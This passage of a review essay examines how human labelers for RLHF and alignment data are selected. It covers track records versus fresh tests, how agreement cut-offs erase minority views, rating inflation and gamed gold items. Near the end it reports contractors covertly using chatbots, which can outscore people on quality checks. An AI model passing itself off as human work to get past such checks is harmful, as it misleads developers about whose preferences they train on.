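Freelance marketplaces have better data on this, because the same people take on very different jobs. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016) analyzed more than a million completed tasks on oDesk (now Upwork). Their models assume that each worker has a separate, hidden quality for each category of work, and estimate it from clients' ratings of that worker and of workers with similar histories. The simplest model sorts past jobs into good and bad, the next allows several grades, and the most complex lets a worker's quality change over time.

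Predictions based on category-specific history were up to 25% more accurate than those based on overall feedback. That figure compares two ways of using a record, so it can't be used as $r$ in the selection formula. The models also predict client satisfaction, which isn't quite the same as good work. In a later paper, *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems for Online Work*, Kokkodis notes that reputation scores tend to be too positive and often don't distinguish one worker from another.

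Kokkodis and Ipeirotis conclude that a marketplace should show clients a different reputation score depending on the job. In labeling, a manager staffing a red-teaming project should therefore look at past red-teaming and give little weight to a score from ranking poems. But if a labeler's 200 gold items are spread evenly over eight kinds of work, each score rests on only 25 items.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, come closest to checking a record against a new test. They had two groups, of 27 and 35 people, answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. The first group identified elephants, clownfish and planes, and then moved on to petunias. The second group started with two types of flower and red foxes, and then moved on to Lenten roses.

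The researchers compared ways of choosing the best seven people from the first group and the best nine from the second. One method used only fresh questions about the new flower and dropped the weaker half of the group after each round. The people it chose were right 77.1% of the time in the first group and 94.4% in the second. When the method also used people's history on the earlier subjects, these figures rose to 78.1% and 95.0%.

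With so few people, gains of a point or less could easily be luck. In the second group, a simpler fresh test that gave everyone the same number of questions reached 95.6%, beating the version that used history. Sun and colleagues also ran simulations, in which history helped by 6.5 points in the best case and hurt slightly in the worst. History helped less as the fresh test grew longer.

Training made a much bigger difference than history did. The fresh questions showed people the correct answer after they replied, and after ten of them, average accuracy rose from 55% to 79% across the whole first group and from 65% to 85% across the second. Identifying an unfamiliar flower is unusually easy to teach, so ten examples are unlikely to have this effect on judgments such as whether a reply is manipulative. But a manager who searches the records for people who already do well may overlook people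 who would learn quickly.

### Alignment work

No published study appears to have followed the same labelers from one alignment project to another and measured whether their scores on the first predicted their work on the second. This is a serious gap, because vendors that choose labelers by past performance presumably have the data to fill it.

The nearest published evidence is an analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* of 97 people who rated how harmful prompts were, on themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers calculated the ratio of how much the person's ratings varied within the theme to how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

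They conclude that inconsistency isn't a stable individual trait that anyone could predict beforehand. Their evidence is that age, education, politics, personality and similar facts predicted almost none of it. That is a good argument against choosing labelers by questionnaire. It doesn't show that past inconsistency fails to predict future inconsistency, and their own figures suggest that it does, at least weakly. The variance in the ratio was 0.008 between people and 0.036 between themes, with 0.026 left over. After allowing for the themes' different averages, the correlation between one person's ratios on two themes is

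$$r = \frac{0.008}{0.008 + 0.026} \approx 0.24$$

A record averaged over 20 themes would predict the ratio on a new theme better, with an $r$ of about 0.45, because much of the luck would cancel out. This estimate is a rough guide at best. Some prompts belonged to several themes, which would push the correlation up. Scaling by each person's overall variation may hide real differences between people, which would push it down. Ratings can also vary within a theme because some prompts are more harmful than others.

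Forecasting is a more encouraging comparison, since forecasters also make difficult judgments before the answers are known. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe a growing body of research in which people with very accurate records tend to stay accurate. In their own data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, intelligence tests taken beforehand also predicted accuracy. But Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, say that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor.

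Forecasting records take a long time to build. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe asking 100 or more questions, waiting six to nine months for the outcomes, and then picking the top 2% of forecasters. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, unlike many preference comparisons. The forecasting results show that good judgment can be a lasting trait when someone can score it properly, but not that an agreement score from a labeling project measures that trait.

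### Testing everyone afresh

Hata and colleagues' result can be read as an argument against keeping records. If a labeler's first 70 answers predict the quality of their work for months, a manager can give every applicant a short test without needing to know their work history.

Fresh tests are already common in AI research. For *Trust or Escalate* (2024), researchers recruited people on Prolific to choose the better of two chatbot replies. They required an approval rate of at least 99%, then gave applicants ten test examples and accepted those who scored above 80%. Twenty-one people passed. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, partly by whether they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), people had to answer seven of ten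 background questions about a scientific paper correctly before rating a video about it, which tested specific knowledge that a general track record would not show.

The selection formula also works for fresh tests. Suppose again that the pool averages 88% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that the gold items are typical of the project. Luck in a test of $n$ items adds a variance of about 1,020/$n$ to the 36 (6²) that comes from real differences, so

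$$r_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{36}{36 + 1020/n}}$$

Ten items give an $r$ of 0.51, 20 give 0.64 and 50 give 0.80. The table shows how many points a manager gains by choosing the people who score in the top 20% on the test alone, or on the best combination of the test and a track record. It assumes the errors in the test and the track record are unrelated.

| Fresh test | No record | Record with $r$ = 0.2 | Record with $r$ = 0.6 |
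|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 items | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 20 items | 5.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 50 items | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

A 20-item test predicts work on the next project better than a record with strong carry-over does. Added to that test's results, a record gains the manager 0.1 points if carry-over is weak and 0.9 if it is strong. With a 50-item test, a record with strong carry-over adds only 0.3 points. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations. On these assumptions, a record is most useful when a fresh test is very short or impossible.

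Testing can cost little on a large project. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives an example of five labelers rating 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, for a total of $5,000. Finding the five by giving 25 applicants a 20-item test would take 500 answers and add $250, or 5%. If each labeler rated only 200 items, the same test would add 50%. A vendor that staffs many small projects therefore has a much stronger reason to keep records than a developer with one large project.

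The real cost can be higher. Zhang and colleagues' first test reduced their 200 highly rated workers to 26, and only 12 of those completed a second, longer test. The tests cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 who qualified. But the first test paid the equivalent of $2 an hour and the second $7.50. Paying $15 an hour for both would raise the cost to about $214 per qualified worker, if the marketplace's fees rose in proportion. Somebody also has to write the gold items, which is quick for pictures of flowers but slow for medical advice or subtle deception, where several experts may need to agree on each answer.

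A fresh test can also select for the wrong thing, as Zhang and colleagues found. Their 12 workers agreed with one another well, and better than three researchers in the field did on the same task. But on a subset of the data, the workers' judgments matched experts' less closely than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. The table's figures depend on the test measuring what the project needs, and adding items won't fix a badly designed test. Applicants may also try harder on a test than they will later, or get the answers from someone who has already taken it.

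A manager can deal with some of these problems by continuing to score people after the test. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes three ways of measuring labelers' reliability within a project, each of which has produced better classification models than trusting everyone equally. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, the researchers estimated each worker's competence from the project's own labels, discarded the lowest scorer's work and weighted the rest. These methods don't require anyone to keep the scores after the project ends.

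### Slow and rare failings

An entry test can't show how people will behave after weeks of the same work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeled the tone of tweets in batches. As the work went on, they more often gave the same label several times in a row, and this was especially true of two of them from the fifth batch onward. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth. Speed alone was a poor warning sign, because the three took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

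Accuracy scores can miss a decline in the quality of a labeler's work. In a study by Hata and colleagues, about 7% of the workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions began repeating stock sentences that would suit almost any picture, but their answers remained factually correct. In RLHF, a labeler might similarly begin to write interchangeable reasons for preferring a reply while still making choices that look sensible.

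Monitoring within a project can catch a decline if the project lasts long enough. One inexpensive way to monitor labelers is to repeat some items, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeler. When people move between short projects, however, each manager may see only the good early weeks. A lasting record could show that someone starts well and gets worse on each project. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites research in which labelers' agreement with their own earlier answers fell over time, but also studies in which people's skills improved with practice. An old score can therefore be too harsh or too generous, and a manager should give it less weight as it ages.

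The best reason to keep long records is to catch rare but serious faults. Suppose a labeler approves a plainly dangerous reply once in every 500 tasks. A 50-item test has about a 10% chance of catching at least one such mistake, whereas a check of 2,000 tasks has a 98% chance. This advantage depends on somebody checking the work. If reviewers check only 200 of the 2,000 tasks, the chance drops to 33%.

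Even then, one dangerous approval could be a slip. A vendor could keep a short log of confirmed serious faults and act when the same person appears in it again, just as CloudResearch looked for repeated complaints. The vendor wouldn't need to carry a general accuracy score from project to project.

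## Whose judgments remain after selection

A developer who removes labelers only for confirmed serious faults should remove few people. Using a cut-off on a general score removes more, and if the score depends on questions that careful people answer differently, it also removes opinions from the data. Whether that is a problem depends on why the developer wants labelers' judgments.

### Three roles for a labeler

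In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes three possible roles for labelers. In the extension role, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they give the designers new information about facts or about what a community believes. In the authority role, they have some right to settle the question because they represent the public. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and doesn't think a lone labeler could have this authority. The group must be random or representative, and the developer must agree to give it a say.

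If labelers are meant to extend the designers' own judgments, it is justified to select them by past performance, measured by their agreement with the designers. But the resulting score only measures agreement with those designers. Someone who has learned one company's rules on political topics may have to unlearn them for the next client, so the score may not be worth carrying over.

A labeler's record on factual questions also justifies selection, provided that the score measures accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Agreement with other labelers is a weaker basis because they may share a blind spot. Coyne adds that people in some situations can foresee harms that outsiders miss, so the pool needs people from varied situations as well as accurate ones.

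Evidence about a community's beliefs can come from two kinds of labeler. Some are good at judging what others think, and a manager could score them by comparing their predictions with a survey. Others give their own opinions, like respondents to a poll, and dropping them for unusual answers would bias the results.

Authority doesn't justify selecting labelers by their answers. A manager may remove someone who doesn't read the items, much as a court may dismiss a juror who sleeps through the trial. But removing people for their answers would let the designers decide the outcome while appearing to defer to the public.

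The table gives Coyne's examples and recommended roles. The last column applies the reasoning above.

| Question | Role | Score that could justify selection |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | Agreement with the designers |
| Is its advice on a medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Accuracy on checked answers |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's beliefs | Accuracy in predicting a survey, or none |
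| Should it take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | None, beyond checks for care and honesty |

The same labeler might answer all four questions in an afternoon, and a single quality score would mix incompatible standards. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. Track records would also need to be kept separately for each kind.

Where no independent standard exists, Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be an appropriate role for labelers. Extension keeps responsibility clearly with the developer, but it gives a few designers a great deal of power. A developer that chooses extension can reasonably narrow its pool of labelers to people who think as it does, but it shouldn't describe their judgments as the public's.

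### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's screening of labelers for InstructGPT is a clear historical example of extension. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using four criteria:

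1. Agreement with the researchers about which text was sensitive.
2. Agreement with the researchers' rankings of model replies.
3. The quality of the applicant's own replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7.
4. The applicant's account of which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for.

The researchers used soft cut-offs of 75% for the two agreement measures and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They included the fourth criterion because they wanted a team that could recognize sensitive content in many areas, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group. Coyne sees a conflict between this criterion, which is meant to find people with independent knowledge, and the agreement tests, which favor people who think like the researchers.

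A 75% cut-off can be demanding. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that the project's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, though the tasks were different.

The InstructGPT team also hired unscreened labelers from the same vendors and used none of their work for training. These labelers still greatly preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of its predecessor, GPT-3. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened labelers. The researchers also split the screened labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the omitted group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on.

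These results suggest that the screening didn't greatly distort the overall verdict, but they are weaker evidence about contested questions. InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with very different values could agree on it, and all five groups in the second test had passed the same screening. The researchers acknowledged that their labelers clearly didn't represent everyone who would use the models. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

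According to Coyne, in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic chose labelers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It didn't filter them by agreement, but it banned a few whose work was very poor. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers picking labelers with high agreement to be "super raters".

Coyne (2026) finds that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. Meta was more open about Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, from samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. But this is a public research dataset, so it doesn't show how Meta chooses labelers for its commercial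 models.

Some projects remove the items annotators disagree on rather than the annotators themselves. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared model outputs, and the researchers removed 15% of the samples because the students couldn't agree on which output was better. Under such a rule, annotators who dissent can stay on the project, but the model isn't given the items they disagreed about.

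### How a cut-off removes a group

Suppose a pool is 80% group A and 20% group B. Everyone is equally careful. On questions with two possible answers, each labeler gives their own group's answer 90% of the time. The groups' answers differ on 30% of items, and the manager always counts A's answer as correct, perhaps because it won a majority vote. Labelers in A score 90% on average. The average for B is

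$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

The manager now requires a score of at least 80% on 50 randomly chosen items. About 99% of A pass, but only 2.3% of B, so B's share of the pool becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.023}{0.2 \times 0.023 + 0.8 \times 0.991} \approx 0.6\%$$

A 75% cut-off would cut B's share to about 2%. If the manager instead scored people only on the 70% of items where the groups agree, both groups would average 90% and pass at the same rate, so B's share would stay at 20%.

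By the usual measures, the 80% cut-off improves the pool. It raises agreement between two randomly chosen labelers on the disputed items from 62% to 81%. The share of labels on those items that give B's answer falls from 26% to about 10%, and nearly all of those that remain are slips by members of A. The labels would therefore give a model trained on them almost no evidence of B's view.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) reports a simulation of a similar pool of 150 labelers, also split 80/20, with five labels on each of 500 items. As the share of disputed items rose, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods still recovered the majority's answers but increasingly missed the minority's. Their estimates of each labeler's care also became less accurate. Estimates from MACE, one of these methods, had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a new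 method that allowed each group its own correct answers. Ivey and colleagues warn that the older methods could lead a manager to mistake good labelers for bad ones.

Groups may differ on far fewer than 30% of items. If A and B differed on 10%, B would average 82%, and 72% of its members would pass the 80% cut-off. One round of selection would reduce B's share only from 20% to 15%.

If the manager tested everyone again for each project, B would have about 15% of the places every time. But if the manager uses track records to limit each project to people who passed all the earlier ones, with 50 new items per project, B's share falls to about 5% after five projects and 1% after ten.

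This loss is hard to reverse. People who no longer get work can't improve their scores, and newcomers from B are scored against a majority vote in which almost every voter belongs to A. If a vendor uses one score for all its clients, people from B also lose work on projects where their views would have been useful.

### Whether disagreement follows groups

In the example, apart from simple slips, people disagree only along group lines. Real disagreements follow group lines less neatly, as one of the most detailed safety datasets shows. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers of people in each combination of age and ethnic group. They removed 19 people for low-quality work, which left 104 judgments of every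 conversation.

In-house safety experts also labeled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse on 4%. Someone who always sided with the majority would therefore score 66% against the experts, the same as group B, and fail an 80% cut-off. A developer might accept that result if it wants its own safety rules applied, but if it wants to know what the public considers safe, it would be rejecting the typical member of the public.

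*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tested how well demographics predict people's ratings in several datasets. They were weak predictors in the DICES data, better for ratings of toxicity and politeness, and best for ratings of conversations between doctors and patients, where age mattered most.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also found mostly small effects in about 3,000 judgments of social media posts about US elections. The strongest link was between political ideology and labeling a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Only 34 workers took part, so a few people's personal habits could look like a political pattern.

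Small average effects can hide consistent objections. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that different groups seemed to follow when judging safety. Most demographic groups had some rules that picked out content the group considered unsafe but the majority had called safe. The method captured less of the disagreement from women, white people, Generation Z and college graduates. Each was the largest group in its category, so the majority vote already reflected more of its views.

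Judgments also differ widely within countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked nationally representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, to choose among four chatbot replies to everyday requests. The replies varied in whether they reflected traditional or secular values and whether they emphasized security or self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions.

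The evidence that labelers' views really differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that those views divide neatly by demographic group. A cut-off could remove a viewpoint while barely changing the pool's mix of ages, genders and races, so a demographic check alone might miss the loss.

Many datasets don't allow even that check. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate speech datasets and found that 78 of them, more than half, reported no labeler demographics. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found that such information was also scarce in datasets of rated arguments. Consistency with experts was one of the main reasons the creators of these datasets gave for choosing particular labelers.

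A pool can also narrow because some people leave and others stay. Hata and colleagues surveyed the MTurk workers who had done at least 100 of their image tasks, and 37% of those invited replied. Of the 305 respondents, 73% were women and 19% were under 30, so the group was older and more female than MTurk workers in general. The respondents may not be typical of everyone invited.

The most active 20% of workers on each project did about 90% of the work. A balanced list of accounts can therefore produce very unbalanced data, so managers should count labels as well as people.

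### Effects on the model

Less is known about how narrowing the pool of labelers affects a trained model. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied a related question. They asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. They then used the representative samples from the United States and Britain to simulate panels that each chose one model for everyone.

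Panels drawn from one group tended to choose models that suited people outside the group less well. In the US sample, panels of 100 white people chose models that the whole population rated higher on average than the models representative panels chose, but non-white people were worse off. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a poorly rated model. No model was the favorite of more than 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside others.

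These panels chose among finished models, so the study doesn't show what happens when a narrow pool trains one. It does show why an average score is an incomplete test. Cai and Li used average win rates to measure the benefits of filtering or reweighting labels, as did Huang and colleagues, but those rates can rise while a minority of users gets a worse model.

Sometimes filtering by agreement carries this risk without any benefit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out labelers with poorer agreement "did not help". Taking the most common answer from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This costs more per item but doesn't require removing anyone from the pool.

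Ivey and colleagues tested whether keeping groups' answers separate leads to better models. They estimated each group's answers after discounting apparent carelessness, and trained classifiers on the results. These classifiers predicted the range of people's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes or raw labels. For offensiveness, the classifiers did not differ significantly. The researchers read the offensiveness examples and found mostly personal disagreements, such as whether swearing makes an encouraging remark offensive.

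One could test selection directly by training one model on everyone's labels and another only on labels from people above the cut-off. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) provides a template. Its researchers trained separate models on feedback from different demographic groups. They also trained models on the same feedback using five ways of handling disagreement. They used another AI model to score the results, but a test of selection would need human judges from the whole original pool, including the people the cut-off had excluded.

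### Carelessness or a different view

Supporters of cut-offs can reply that many unusual answers don't express anyone's considered view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRISM participant who rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, someone rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

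Repeated items can separate such labelers from careful dissenters. In the earlier example, members of A and B give the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A careless labeler who gives A's answer 66% of the time on every kind of item has the same score as a member of B but repeats an answer only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). The last column shows how many would pass a test requiring 14 matching answers on 20 repeated items.

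| Labeler | Score against A's answers | Same answer twice | Pass the repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, group A | 90% | 82% | 95% |
| Careful, group B | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| Careless | 66% | 55% | 13% |

These figures assume that people don't remember their first answers and that their slips are random.

A manager can also look at which items the low scorers get wrong. Members of B mostly "fail" on the same disputed items, and any two of them agree on 82% of all items, compared with only 55% for two careless labelers of the kind in the table. Low scorers who agree with one another may therefore share a view, but they may also be copying answers, so someone should read the items before deciding.

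A consistency test can miss differences in how people interpret a question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both can still be perfectly consistent. Asking for reasons can reveal the misunderstanding. In Community Alignment, 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation.

Filtering out highly inconsistent labelers can also reverse the majority's judgment, as it did on 18.6% of prompts in a study by Ghafouri and colleagues. The more consistent half of labelers rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. This link may come partly from how consistency is measured, since someone who rates everything in a category near 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

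Since demographics didn't predict inconsistency, such a filter seems unlikely to exclude an entire group, but managers should still check whom it removes. The 19 people Aroyo and colleagues removed had shown signs of low effort, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Going by the counts before and after, they removed 14 of 61 men, 5 of 62 women and none of the 22 Latino raters. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the difference, but even a filter that ignores people's opinions can change a pool's makeup.

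### Ways to limit the narrowing

The simplest remedy is to score people only on items with defensible answers, such as checkable facts or cases where a broad panel agrees. This kept B at 20% in the example. These items are hard to identify, because a manager who has consulted only group A won't know which ones B would dispute. If one scored item in ten is disputed, B's share again falls by a quarter in a single round. Doing well on easy items is also weak evidence of skill on hard ones, so scores on them are better for removing careless people than for ranking careful ones.

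Quotas can reserve places for each group, but they don't correct the score. If the manager fills B's places with the members of B who best match A's answers, the pool will look balanced while losing much of B's view, so each group needs its own standard. Quotas also require managers to record demographics, which intrudes on labelers' privacy, and the law may forbid hiring on that basis, as OpenAI found. Weak demographic effects in safety data suggest that the usual categories may be the wrong ones. Ivey and colleagues note that a manager could instead group labelers by how they answer, though they didn't test this.

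Recovering a small group's answers also takes many labels per item. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five labels per item recovered a minority's answers with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the pool. When it made up 10%, more than 15 labels per item would have been needed. Assigning some members of the group to every item would be cheaper than adding labels at random.

Fresh random panels suit questions where labelers have authority or are being polled, but not tasks such as checking medication doses. Each project starts again from the wider population, so losses from selection don't accumulate. These panels needn't be expensive. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for 1,500 people before fees. But they recruited on Prolific, which screens people by past performance, so a panel that is new to a project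 may already reflect track records kept elsewhere.

A developer could combine the approaches by using experienced labelers for most of the work and giving a sample of the same items to a fresh panel. Large differences between the two groups' labels would show where the experienced labelers had come to judge differently from the public. The developer could then decide which group's view it wanted on those items.

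Another remedy is to train models that keep different labelers' views separate. In jury learning, which Coyne cites as an example of the authority role, a system models every labeler and the developer chooses whose predicted votes count. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) considers the labeler's group, the group a text targets and the content together. It reports better toxicity detection and smaller disparities between groups.

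Results elsewhere are mixed. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) found larger gains on a small dataset chosen for its contested examples than on another. Simply telling a language model a labeler's demographics gave inconsistent results and sometimes made its predictions worse. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compared ways of adapting models to people's sensitivity to toxic language. The best method differed between racial groups, and one method made the match worse for people of mixed race. The details are uncertain because the groups differed in size and the study relied on automatic toxicity scores.

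These methods can preserve only the views of people who did the labeling, so they can't restore the views of people excluded by an earlier cut-off. They also need replies that let people express different preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model generated four replies in the usual way, the set included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. With the usual method, even labelers from a representative pool would often have had no traditional reply to choose.

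## How records are gamed and lose their meaning

A score helps in choosing labelers only while it depends on the quality of their work. It can stop depending on quality if clients no longer give bad scores or if labelers earn good scores without doing good work.

### Clients who stop giving bad scores

MTurk's approval rating is an extreme case. Hauser and colleagues report that researchers who used CloudResearch rejected only 0.5% of 40 million submissions, although studies of data quality typically find that 8% to 12% of responses are poor. Almost half of these researchers had never rejected a submission.

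Suppose clients reject only poor submissions, and reject one in 20 of those at random. A worker who does every task badly can then expect an approval rating of 95%, a cut-off that many researchers use. A 99% cut-off would exclude that worker, but someone who does a fifth of their tasks badly would still average 99%.

Clients have understandable reasons to be lenient. Checking takes time, and no clear standard separates poor work from acceptable work. Rejecting work on MTurk withholds payment, which many university ethics boards forbid researchers to do. A rejection may also punish someone who worked in good faith.

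Many clients are also lenient about suspected AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written answers in their crowdsourced data. Of those 44, 39% rejected submissions and 39% blocked workers, but only 16% flagged or reported anyone to the marketplace, and 30% took no action.

Ratings can also lose their meaning gradually. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labor market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Some of that could reflect better work, so the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the employer's written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become warmer, but the stars had risen much more. They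 attribute over half of the increase to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

For a time, the marketplace also asked employers whether they would hire the person again, and promised not to show their answers to workers or other employers. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of the employers who said they would definitely not rehire someone, 28% publicly gave that person at least four stars.

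Filippas and colleagues think employers mainly want to avoid harming a worker's prospects. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating hurts the worker, so a kind employer gives five, and the average rises again. They could test this because, after ten months, the marketplace began publishing each worker's average private score, in batches that generally hid who had given which score. The private scores began rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Workers couldn't retaliate against an employer they couldn't identify, so sympathy explains the rise better than fear of retaliation does.

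Any labeling score that depends on someone's willingness to give a bad grade is open to the same pressure. Outlier's reviewers are labelers themselves and know how a bad grade can hurt a labeler. Accuracy on gold items is less exposed to this pressure because no reviewer decides how lenient to be.

Generous ratings can still be useful if people complain when something goes badly wrong. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood. MTurk's clients complained too rarely for its rating to work that well.

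### Labelers who improve only the score

Workers can game their records by learning to recognize the checks. Attention checks are often absurd statements hidden in a questionnaire, such as "I work 28 hours in a typical workday". Researchers reuse them, and Hauser and colleagues note that MTurk workers learned from experience to pass them. A worker who can spot the checks can skim everything else. Gold items have the same weakness if managers reuse them across projects or labelers share the answers.

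Suppose a labeler recognizes 75% of the gold items and gets all of those right. On everything else, including the real work, the labeler is right 60% of the time. The expected gold score is

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.90$$

Adding more items from the same leaked set only makes the manager more confident in the 90%. If ten projects use that set, the labeler's track record will look like excellent evidence of skill.

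A labeler's ordinary work can reveal that a high gold score is misleading. On two-way choices, if errors are unrelated, someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with an 85% accurate labeler on 57% of items, while someone who is right 90% of the time will agree on 78%. A high gold score combined with low agreement is therefore suspicious, though a labeler with an unusual point of view could produce the same combination on contested questions.

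A labeler can also borrow or buy an account with a good record, or open a new one after a ban. The score then describes someone other than the person doing the work. In 2018, MTurk clients noticed a wave of nonsense answers and blamed bots. Follow-up research suggested that many came from people outside the United States who used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, to reach tasks reserved for Americans.

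Scale AI reportedly had similar trouble on a project for Google that was meant to use experts. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents and interviewed former workers. "Spammers" filled the project with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024, according to the documents. A former manager said nobody verified degrees and that a staffing team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Many of the spammers were paid anyway, and some who lost access returned using a VPN.

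Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can filter out bad work and still pay for it. Some of the memos told managers to reject or remove people from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. A reliable record of each person's work would have let managers judge people individually instead of by country.

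More recent cases involve chatbots. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 22) that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI to do their work. One contractor described seeing AI use "all the time" and said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which said that it immediately removes from the project anyone it confirms has used AI. It is unclear from this whether that person can join another project.

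Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose between replies at random or deliberately chose the worst. This is sabotage rather than an attempt to earn a better score, but someone who did it only on tasks that were clearly not tests could keep a good record.

Chatbots threaten gold items more than leaked answers do, because a chatbot can also answer items nobody has seen before. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which three chatbots scored better than people on nearly all measures of survey quality. A labeler who has a chatbot do all the work might therefore have one of the best records in the pool. The developer would then be paying human rates for another model's preferences and training its own model to share them.

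### How common AI use is

Most of the published rates are for people who take surveys, often on marketplaces that labelers also use. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

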